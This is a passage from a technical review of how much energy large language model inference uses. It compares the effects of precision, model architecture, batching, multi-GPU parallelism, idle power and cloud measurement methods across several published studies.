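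Differences between models were usually larger than differences between settings. On 100 programming problems, the best set-ups used 11 to 12 kJ with Llama-3B, 16 kJ with Qwen-4B, 18 to 20 kJ with Llama-8B and 52 to 54 kJ with Qwen-32B. The effects of settings that Zine and colleagues found are too small to bring Qwen-32B level with Llama-3B. But Qwen-4B and Llama-8B are close enough that a different vLLM configuration could plausibly reverse their order.

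### Numerical precision

Lower precision gives the GPU less data to move. In Yang and Armour's matched pairs, the 8-bit (FP8) versions used 27% less energy than the 16-bit (BF16) versions, and their overall score fell by a median of only 0.15 points. The saving varied by platform. FP8 versions used 0.69 times as much energy as BF16 versions on the RTX PRO 6000, 0.79 times as much on the server with eight H100s and 0.84 times as much on the RTX 5090. Each platform ran different models, so the hardware may not explain all of this variation.

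Chung and colleagues found that the number of simultaneous requests can turn the saving into a loss:

| Requests at once | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Change in energy with FP8 | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +13% to +56% | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | −12% to +32% | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −29% to 0% | −11% |

FP8 adds steps that convert and rescale numbers. When a GPU handles few requests at once, these steps make up a large part of the work, and its faster 8-bit circuits are mostly idle. Yang and Armour kept their machines fully loaded, so a developer who sends one request at a time may not see the 27% saving they found.

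The code that performs the low-precision arithmetic affects energy use as much as the number of bits does. Basta (2026), a master's thesis also titled *Towards Green AI*, tested ten ways of compressing models to 8 or 4 bits on four types of NVIDIA GPU. Two 8-bit methods with specialised code saved the most energy. Several 4-bit methods saved less, and less consistently, because current GPUs have limited support for 4-bit arithmetic. One of the two best methods, EETQ, did not run on the H100.

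The best 8-bit methods were up to four times as efficient as the uncompressed models on tasks with very short answers. But Basta's baseline was FP32, a 32-bit format, so this result can't be compared with the saving that Yang and Armour found relative to BF16. If a model uses 8 J in FP32, 4 J in BF16 and 2 J in an 8-bit format, the 8-bit version saves 75% relative to FP32 but 50% relative to BF16. A claim about precision needs to include both formats, the GPU and the serving software.

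### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Among dense models of one family, energy per token rises with size. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few groups of its parameters, called experts, for each token. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. In tests by Chung and colleagues, the dense Qwen 3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 30B-A3B.

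The mixture-of-experts model used 28% as much energy as the other model. An estimate based on total parameters would have been about 100%, and one based on active parameters about 10%.

A model with fewer active parameters can use more energy. Qwen 3 235B-A22B has 22 billion active parameters, but it used more energy per token than the dense 32B model because it needed more GPUs to hold all 235 billion parameters.

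Serving many requests together also weakens the link between active parameters and energy. Different requests use different experts, so the GPU reads more of the model at each step. In their offloading test with 14 to 131 requests running at once, Yang and Armour estimated that each step used between 27% and 97% of the experts.

Across all configurations in one study, energy had a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.52 with active parameters, against 0.70 to 0.79 with the number of generated tokens. A formula fitted to dense models can therefore be badly wrong for mixture-of-experts models. Findings about software settings may not transfer either. Zine and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models because these use different attention code from dense models, so the study's findings about vLLM options apply only to dense models.

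Parameter count doesn't reliably predict energy use, even among dense models of the same size. In the ten models that Solovyeva and Castor tested, longer prompts raised the energy of the first decoded tokens by 1.3% in Phi4-4B but by almost half in CodeLlama-7B, from 5.2 to 7.7 J.

They suggest that differences in attention and key-value cache storage are responsible. The models' designs support this. The four with the clearest increases (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGemma and Phi3.5) cache a separate set of keys and values for each attention head. The other six use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set, so their caches are smaller and quicker to read.

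Energy per token has another weakness when the models come from different families, because the same text can produce a different number of tokens in each. The same long prompts averaged 5,555 tokens with CodeLlama-7B and 4,287 with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. If both models used 1 J per token, CodeLlama would still use 30% more energy to process the same text. Energy per task avoids this problem.

### State-space, hybrid and diffusion models

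Solovyeva and Castor tested only transformers, which refer back to the earlier tokens to generate each new one. Some findings about transformers probably don't apply to designs that generate tokens differently.

A state-space model such as Mamba replaces a transformer's growing cache with a fixed-size summary, which it updates after every token. Its energy use per token should therefore stay about the same as the text gets longer. Unlike in transformers, long answers also shouldn't crowd other requests out of the GPU's memory. Both kinds of model still use energy to read their parameters for each token, so a comparison on short prompts would show little of the difference.

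Suppose a state-space model uses 6 J per token at any length. CodeLlama-7B uses about 5.2 J per token at the start of a short programming problem, plus roughly 0.5 J for every thousand tokens in the prompt. If that rise is steady, the state-space model becomes more efficient beyond about 1,900 tokens. CodeLlama would therefore rank first on a benchmark of short programming problems but second on one that uses whole code repositories.

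Hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention layers, so their energy use should rise with sequence length, but more slowly than a transformer's. Yang and Armour tested some hybrid models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, but grouped their results by developer, thinking mode, precision and hardware, not by layer type. Nemotron models also differ from the others in training and answer length, so an advantage for Nemotron would not be evidence for hybrid models in general.

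Diffusion language models depart further from the transformers in these studies. They start with a block of masked or random tokens and refine the whole block over several passes, so there is no prefill followed by one step per token. Energy depends mainly on the number of passes and the size of the block:

$$E \approx \text{number of passes} \times \text{energy per pass}$$

The closest measurements here come from models that generate images by a similar process. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Hunyuan-DiT 1.2 (1.5 billion parameters) used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8.1 billion), largely because it ran 50 passes instead of 28. Users can often choose the number of passes, so the same text model could have several energy figures, each for a different level of output quality.

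These measurements show that the number of passes can affect energy use more than model size does, but they can't show how a diffusion language model compares with a transformer. That comparison requires both models to answer the same problems on the same GPU. The tester should report energy per finished answer, because a diffusion model may spend energy on positions in the block that the final answer leaves empty. For state-space and hybrid models, the most useful addition is energy per token measured at several prompt lengths, such as 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, because the choice of a single length can favour either design.

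## Carrying results to multi-GPU servers and cloud services

Most of the energy tests above ran a model on one GPU, and many sent it one request at a time. Commercial services answer many people at once and often spread one model over several GPUs, and the companies that run them may not publish power readings. Al Mamun and Uddin warn that their results may not hold for cloud services or machines with several GPUs. The biggest reason is probably the difference in how many requests run at once.

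### Why a busy server uses less energy per token

Energy per token is power divided by speed:

$$\text{energy per token} = \frac{\text{power}}{\text{tokens per second}}$$

Suppose a GPU draws 300 W while it generates 50 tokens per second for one user, so each token uses 6 J. With 20 users at once, the same GPU draws 450 W and generates 500 tokens per second, so each token uses 0.9 J. Each user now gets 25 tokens per second instead of 50, which limits how many users an operator will serve at once on the GPU.

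Batching lowers energy use per token because the GPU reads the model's parameters from memory once per decode step, whether that step produces one token or twenty. The GPU also draws some power regardless of its workload, and a faster run spreads that energy over more tokens. The gains level off once the arithmetic circuits are fully busy, or stop earlier if the requests' key-value caches fill the memory.

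A real server moves between these states. If the GPU in the example is full half the time and has one user for the other half, it averages 375 W and 275 tokens per second, or 1.4 J per token. If it is full only a tenth of the time, it uses 3.3 J per token.

Yang and Armour measured an average 6.6-fold gap in energy per token between serving one request at a time and filling an eight-GPU server, with individual gaps ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times. They tested three mixture-of-experts models with and without thinking, and one dense model with 70 billion parameters. Each run reproduced the prompt and answer lengths of real benchmark requests and lasted 256 seconds after a warm-up. With a single request, energy per token rose with the number of active parameters, from 9.8 J at 12 billion to 33 J for the dense model.

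That range matters more than the average when ranking models. Suppose two models use the same energy per token when they answer one request at a time. If a full server cuts one model's energy per token by a factor of 2.9 and the other's by 18.5, the first will use 6.4 times as much energy per token as the second. Part of the range comes from the benchmarks rather than the models, so 6.4 is the largest shift possible in these data.

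The number of requests needed to fill a machine also varies. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder 30B-A3B on one B200 gained little beyond about 512 simultaneous requests, while DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, was still gaining on eight B200s at the largest batch that fitted in memory. In *TokenPowerBench*, a benchmark of power use during inference, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a two- to threefold drop in energy per token between 32 and 1,024 requests, with the steepest part before 256. Two studies that both use batching can therefore measure very different energy per token. A study should report how many requests ran at once, because the limit set in the software may be much higher.

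### Savings that reverse under load

Whether speculative decoding saves energy depends on how busy the GPU is. In this technique, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, tested it with two pairs of models and four guessed tokens at a time. Speculative decoding cut energy use by up to 29% at batch sizes of 16 or less, but increased it by 26% at a batch size of 128. At that size the GPU was already busy, so the draft model and the rejected guesses only added work.

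Whether low precision saves energy can also depend on load. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, found that models with 8-bit integer weights often used two to three times as much energy per decoded token as the 32-bit versions. Their software had to unpack the weights before each calculation, and the H100 drew about 120 W in the gaps between operations. Yang and Armour's 8-bit versions saved 27% on fully loaded machines. The two studies used different 8-bit formats and code, so load is not the only possible explanation, but Chung and colleagues found that FP8 increased energy use with small batches and reduced it with larger ones.

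Measurements under light load can also understate how much more energy one model uses than another. Fernandez and colleagues compared OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, with a dense model that has about as many active parameters. OLMoE used up to 54% more energy, and the gap widened with batch size. Its expert layers ran 20% slower than the equivalent dense layers when processing one request and 63% slower when processing eight.

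Another problem with older batching methods is that they pad short prompts to the length of the longest one in the batch. When Delavande and colleagues batched requests this way, energy per prompt token was lowest with two requests and nearly 25% higher with sixteen, while energy per generated token kept falling. Both figures divide the same energy, so they could move in opposite directions only if the ratio of generated to prompt tokens changed with batch size. Testers comparing batch sizes should check that the model processed and generated the same amount of text at each size.

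### How requests arrive

Real users don't send requests in neat batches. The average number in progress depends on how often they arrive and how long each one takes:

$$\text{requests in progress} = \text{arrivals per second} \times \text{seconds per request}$$

If two requests arrive per second and each takes three seconds, the server handles six at once on average. If each takes 0.4 seconds, it handles fewer than one, so batching can do very little.

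Energy studies have hardly tested whether their results carry over to multi-GPU servers and cloud services. Fernandez and colleagues used only the lengths of prompts and answers from logs of real chat and coding services. They grouped requests of similar length and assumed the largest batches that fitted in memory. In this simulation, vLLM used 38 to 73% less energy than an unoptimised program. The simulation left out when requests arrived, so the result describes a service that always has requests waiting.

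Delavande and colleagues varied the timing of 10,000 requests sent to Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 through Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's serving program. They report 0.12 Wh per request for the Transformers library, which handled requests one after another, and 0.0096 Wh for the server when requests came in bursts. When requests arrived exactly 500 milliseconds apart, the server used 0.0011 Wh per request, about a hundredth of the Transformers figure.

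The first drop, a factor of 12.5, is plausible, though it combines batching with faster software. The last figure, 0.0011 Wh per request, can't be right as described. It equals 4 J, which would mean the H100 averaged 8 W at two requests per second. A GPU that draws 120 W when idle uses at least 60 J per request at that rate. Perhaps the requests reached the server faster than planned, or the energy tracking left out the idle time between them. The paper also describes its baseline as 16-bit in one place and 32-bit in another. The hundredfold saving is therefore not a reliable estimate for a real service.

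A more useful test would send requests at random times, at several average rates, and report the energy per request at each rate, including the energy used between requests.

### Splitting a model across GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so there are no single-GPU results to carry over for them. Llama 3 405B needs at least 780 GB in 16-bit precision, more than the combined memory of eight of the 94 GB H100s in Niu and colleagues' cluster.

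The usual solution is tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations in each layer among the GPUs. They work at the same time and exchange partial results before starting the next layer. The exchange takes time, and a GPU that finishes early draws power while it waits for the others. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, so a GPU waits whenever the one before it has nothing to pass on.

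Adding GPUs makes answers faster but usually increases energy use. Fernandez and colleagues ran a fixed workload one request at a time. Compared with one GPU, two GPUs cut the running time by 40% and raised energy use by 29%, while four cut the time by 61% and raised energy use by 55%. Four GPUs running for 39% of the time use 1.56 times as much GPU time, which roughly matches the extra energy.

Chung and colleagues found the same pattern with batches. When they added GPUs and kept the number of requests fixed, energy per token rose in every comparison on the B200 and in 93% of those on the H100. Adding a GPU can still lower energy per token when memory limits the batch size. GPT-OSS-120B fits on one H100 but leaves room for only 64 requests. A second H100 raised that limit to 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%. One B200, which has more than twice the memory of an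 H100, could already handle 3,072 requests, so a second only added overhead.

GPUs waiting for one another can also distort a comparison between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model. Chung and colleagues split the attention step of the 16-bit Qwen 3 Coder 480B among GPUs, but a limitation in vLLM at the time prevented them from doing the same for the 8-bit version. Each GPU handled its own requests instead, and those with short requests waited for those with long ones. The 8-bit version used more energy at every batch size, whereas a single-GPU test at high load would lead a buyer to expect it to use less.

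Niu and colleagues compared ways of splitting three models with 180 to 480 billion parameters across 16 H100s. Pure tensor parallelism used the least energy under all three workloads. The worst mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism used about 40 J more per token under the standard load and over 60 J more under the heaviest. Every test used all 16 GPUs, so the comparison can't show whether fewer GPUs would have used less energy.

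Those energy measurements are also a poor guide to energy use on other clusters. In the same study's test of precision, Llama 3 405B generated only about 48 to 63 tokens per second in the largest batches. Yang and Armour's dense 70-billion-parameter model generated about 97 tokens per second while serving a single request on eight H100s. Llama 3 405B has almost six times as many parameters, but a full batch should more than make up for that, so its 16 GPUs probably spent much of their time waiting.

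The best evidence that model rankings hold on multi-GPU hardware comes from Yang and Armour's comparison of four platforms, described earlier. The ranking on a pair of RTX A6000s, which split each model by tensor parallelism, was almost exactly the same as on a single RTX PRO 6000. Those models all fitted within 96 GB. The larger models ran only on the eight-GPU server, so the test can't show whether the agreement extends from one GPU to eight.

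### What a cloud customer can measure

*TokenPowerBench* defines levels of measurement by what the user can access, from GPU readings alone to server controllers and rack meters. A customer who rents a virtual machine often gets only the GPU readings. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues, for example, had to assume a value for the processor's power on their virtual machine. A customer who calls a model over the internet gets no power readings.

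GPU energy and running time are still enough to compare models on one rented GPU. Renting the whole server is safer, because other customers' work can slow the shared processor and memory. Fernandez and colleagues used up to four GPUs in shared eight-GPU servers. In 98% of their checks, less than a fifth of the server's memory was in use, so interference from other users was probably small.

Energy use is much harder to measure when a customer rents only a fraction of a GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card into up to seven partitions, each with its own share of the processing units and memory. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (Vamja, Ray and colleagues, 2025) points out that an A100 reports how busy each partition is but reports power only for the whole card. A customer who treats that reading as their own also counts the energy used by other customers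 on the card.

The researchers trained statistical models to estimate each partition's power from its activity. When two language models ran side by side, the estimates added up to about 40% more than the card's measured power. Part of the difficulty is that calculations running together can draw less power than the sum of what each draws alone, as two kinds of calculation did in one test on the older V100.

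Their remedy is to scale the estimates until they match the measured total. The method first sets aside the card's idle power and divides it by partition size. It then divides the rest, the active power, in proportion to the estimates:

$$P_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}\,P_{\text{idle}} + \frac{\hat{P}_k}{\sum_j \hat{P}_j}\,P_{\text{active}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the size of partition $k$ and $\hat{P}_k$ is its estimated active power. Suppose an A100 draws 285 W, of which 85 W is idle power, and two customers have partitions of sizes 2 and 3. The models estimate their active power at 120 W and 160 W, a total of 280 W, but the true total is 200 W. Scaling the estimates to sum to 200 W gives 86 W and 114 W. Adding idle power in proportion to partition size, 34 W and 51 W, gives 120 W and 165 W, which sum to 285 W.

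The total is now right, but nobody can check the split, since no sensor measures a partition. Vamja and colleagues kept one customer's work constant and started another's. The first customer's estimated share changed when they used a general-purpose model, but barely changed when they used a model trained on each partition's activity. That may be good enough for a carbon report, but it is weak support for a claim that one model uses 10% less energy than another.

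### Who is responsible for idle power

Services keep models loaded so that users don't have to wait for them. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured what this costs in power. A program opens a session with an NVIDIA GPU, known as a CUDA context, before it can load a model. By default, the open session keeps the processor clock at a high speed even when the GPU has nothing to do:

| GPU | Idle, no session | Idle, session open | Difference |
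|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 72 W | 122 W | 50 W |
| A100 (PCIe) | 54 W | 80 W | 26 W |
| L40S | 36 W | 103 W | 67 W |
| B200 | 182 W | 234 W | 52 W |

The amount of data in the GPU's memory changed the power by less than 1 W, so keeping a large model loaded draws about the same power as keeping a small one loaded on the same card. Spreading a model over four H100s added about 54 W per GPU, or roughly 216 W in total. Data parallelism, in which each GPU runs its own copy of the model, added about 51 W per GPU.

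These results may also explain why two studies mentioned earlier subtracted different amounts of idle power on an A100, 46.82 W in one and 76.7 W in the other. The first figure is close to Vadari's reading with no session open, and the second is close to the reading with a session open. This is only a guess because cards differ, but a study that subtracts idle power should state whether a session was open when it was measured.

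On a service with little traffic, a GPU can use far more energy idling than answering requests. Suppose an H100 receives one request a minute and spends two seconds on it at 300 W, which takes 600 J. Idling at 122 W for the other 58 seconds takes another 7,100 J. If the customer rents the whole card, all of that energy should be attributed to them, since nobody else can use it. On a shared service, the provider could argue that the card would have drawn 72 W anyway and count only the extra 50 W, or 2,900 J. The total for the same request is therefore 600, 3,500 or 7,700 J, depending on whether none, some or all of the idle energy is counted.

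Vadari also calculates when unloading the model saves energy. Loading a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 45 seconds at 300 W, or 13,500 J. At 50 W of extra idle power, keeping it loaded uses that much in four and a half minutes. A setting in recent NVIDIA drivers removed 95 to 100% of the extra power by letting the clock drop, but the first request after a pause took about 0.15 seconds longer on an H100.

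GPUs are often almost idle while a job is running. Vadari cites a 31-day study of 756 GPUs by Lei and colleagues, in which this state accounted for 19.7% of job time and 10.7% of energy. For jobs that served models, it accounted for 61% of the time. A benchmark that keeps its GPU busy leaves out this idle time and the energy used during it.

### Estimating the energy of closed services

Google has measured Gemini's energy use on its own machines, but outsiders can't meter a closed service. They usually multiply the number of tokens by an assumed energy per token, which depends on how many requests the service runs at once. Response speed doesn't reveal that number, because a user who receives 25 tokens per second could be one of twenty people sharing a fast GPU or the only user of a slow one.

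Yang and Armour's dense 70-billion-parameter model used 33 J per token with one request, so a 500-token answer would use 4.6 Wh. If a full server reduces that by a factor within the range they report, the same answer uses between 0.25 and 1.6 Wh, a roughly sixfold range. Public estimates that start from single-request tests are therefore likely to overstate what a busy service uses. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026), which Yang and Armour cite, starts instead from published speeds and power figures. This avoids the single-request problem as long as the published speeds match what the service achieves.

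Theoretical estimates can be too low. Fernandez and colleagues calculated the energy a workload would need if the GPU always ran at its rated speed and power. Their estimate for vLLM, based on measured batches, was 27 to 64% higher than this, and their estimate for the unoptimised program was two to six times as high.

In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) compared local models on a Mac Studio with commercial cloud models, estimating 5.9 to 10.3 Wh per query for the local models and 1.6 Wh for the cloud models without measuring power for either. The local estimates are measured running time multiplied by an assumed 140 W. The cloud estimate is a value from the literature, about 2 Wh per 1,000 tokens, multiplied by an assumed 800 tokens.

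All three cloud models in the comparison therefore have the same estimate, 1.6 Wh, although their average response times were 17, 42 and 51 seconds. Leitch calls the comparison a scenario analysis and puts the uncertainty in the cloud and server power figures at 50% either way. An error of that size alone would not reverse the result, but a cloud model that wrote about 3,000 tokens, including reasoning hidden from the user, would use as much energy as the best local model.

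Leitch then considers a company that buys its own hardware and keeps it busy 30% of the time, and finds 19 Wh per query for the Mac against 37 Wh for a server with two H100s. Both figures need correcting. Leitch's formula for the server gives 15.9 Wh, and the Mac's figure assumes it draws full power while idle, although Leitch puts its idle power at 25 W. Calculating both the same way gives 8.3 Wh for the Mac and 15.9 Wh for the server, so the Mac still comes out about twice as efficient.

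That advantage depends on assuming that the two-GPU server draws 5,600 W when busy, the rated power of eight H100s. If its busy and idle power were half what Leitch assumes, the two machines would be about equal.

### Which single-GPU findings carry over

Absolute energy figures transfer least reliably between systems. A figure of 5 J per token, measured on one GPU with one user, could be well under 1 J on a fully loaded server, or several times higher on a rented card that idles most of the day. Multiplying it by a company's daily tokens won't give a reliable estimate of its energy use unless the measurement was made under a similar load.

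Large gaps between models are much more likely to carry over, provided the test and the service run under a similar load. Tensor parallelism, like a change of GPU, is very unlikely to reverse a gap such as the 27-fold one between Granite-4.2-30B with thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B without it. A gap measured with one request at a time has to be wider, because moving to a full server can change the ratio between two models by a factor of as much as 6.4. In Al Mamun and Uddin's tests, Gemma3:27B had four times the emissions of CodeLlama:34B. If they sent requests one at a time, that gap could disappear or reverse on a full server.

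Differences in answer length should carry over better than differences in energy per token, because a model that writes ten times as many tokens does so on any server. Under heavy load, long answers also take up memory that other requests could use, so the extra energy used for thinking is more likely to grow than to shrink on a busy service.

Savings from software settings measured at batch size 1 are the least reliable, as speculative decoding shows. The relative energy use of prompting strategies may change too. Self-consistency used almost five times as much energy as chain-of-thought because it collects five solutions. On a server with spare capacity, the five could run together as a small batch and use much less than five times the energy of one. On a full server, they would displace other requests, and the ratio would return to roughly five.

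Tests on a single GPU can help researchers predict how models will compare on a server, if they run each model with one request, with about sixteen at once, and with as many as memory allows. If the models rank the same by energy use at all three loads, the ranking will probably hold for a service running at a load in between. If the ranking changes, the study should report which model uses less energy at each load. A model too large for one GPU should be tested on the same number of GPUs that the operator plans to use, since Chung and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-120B show that adding a second GPU can either cut energy use by two thirds or increase it.
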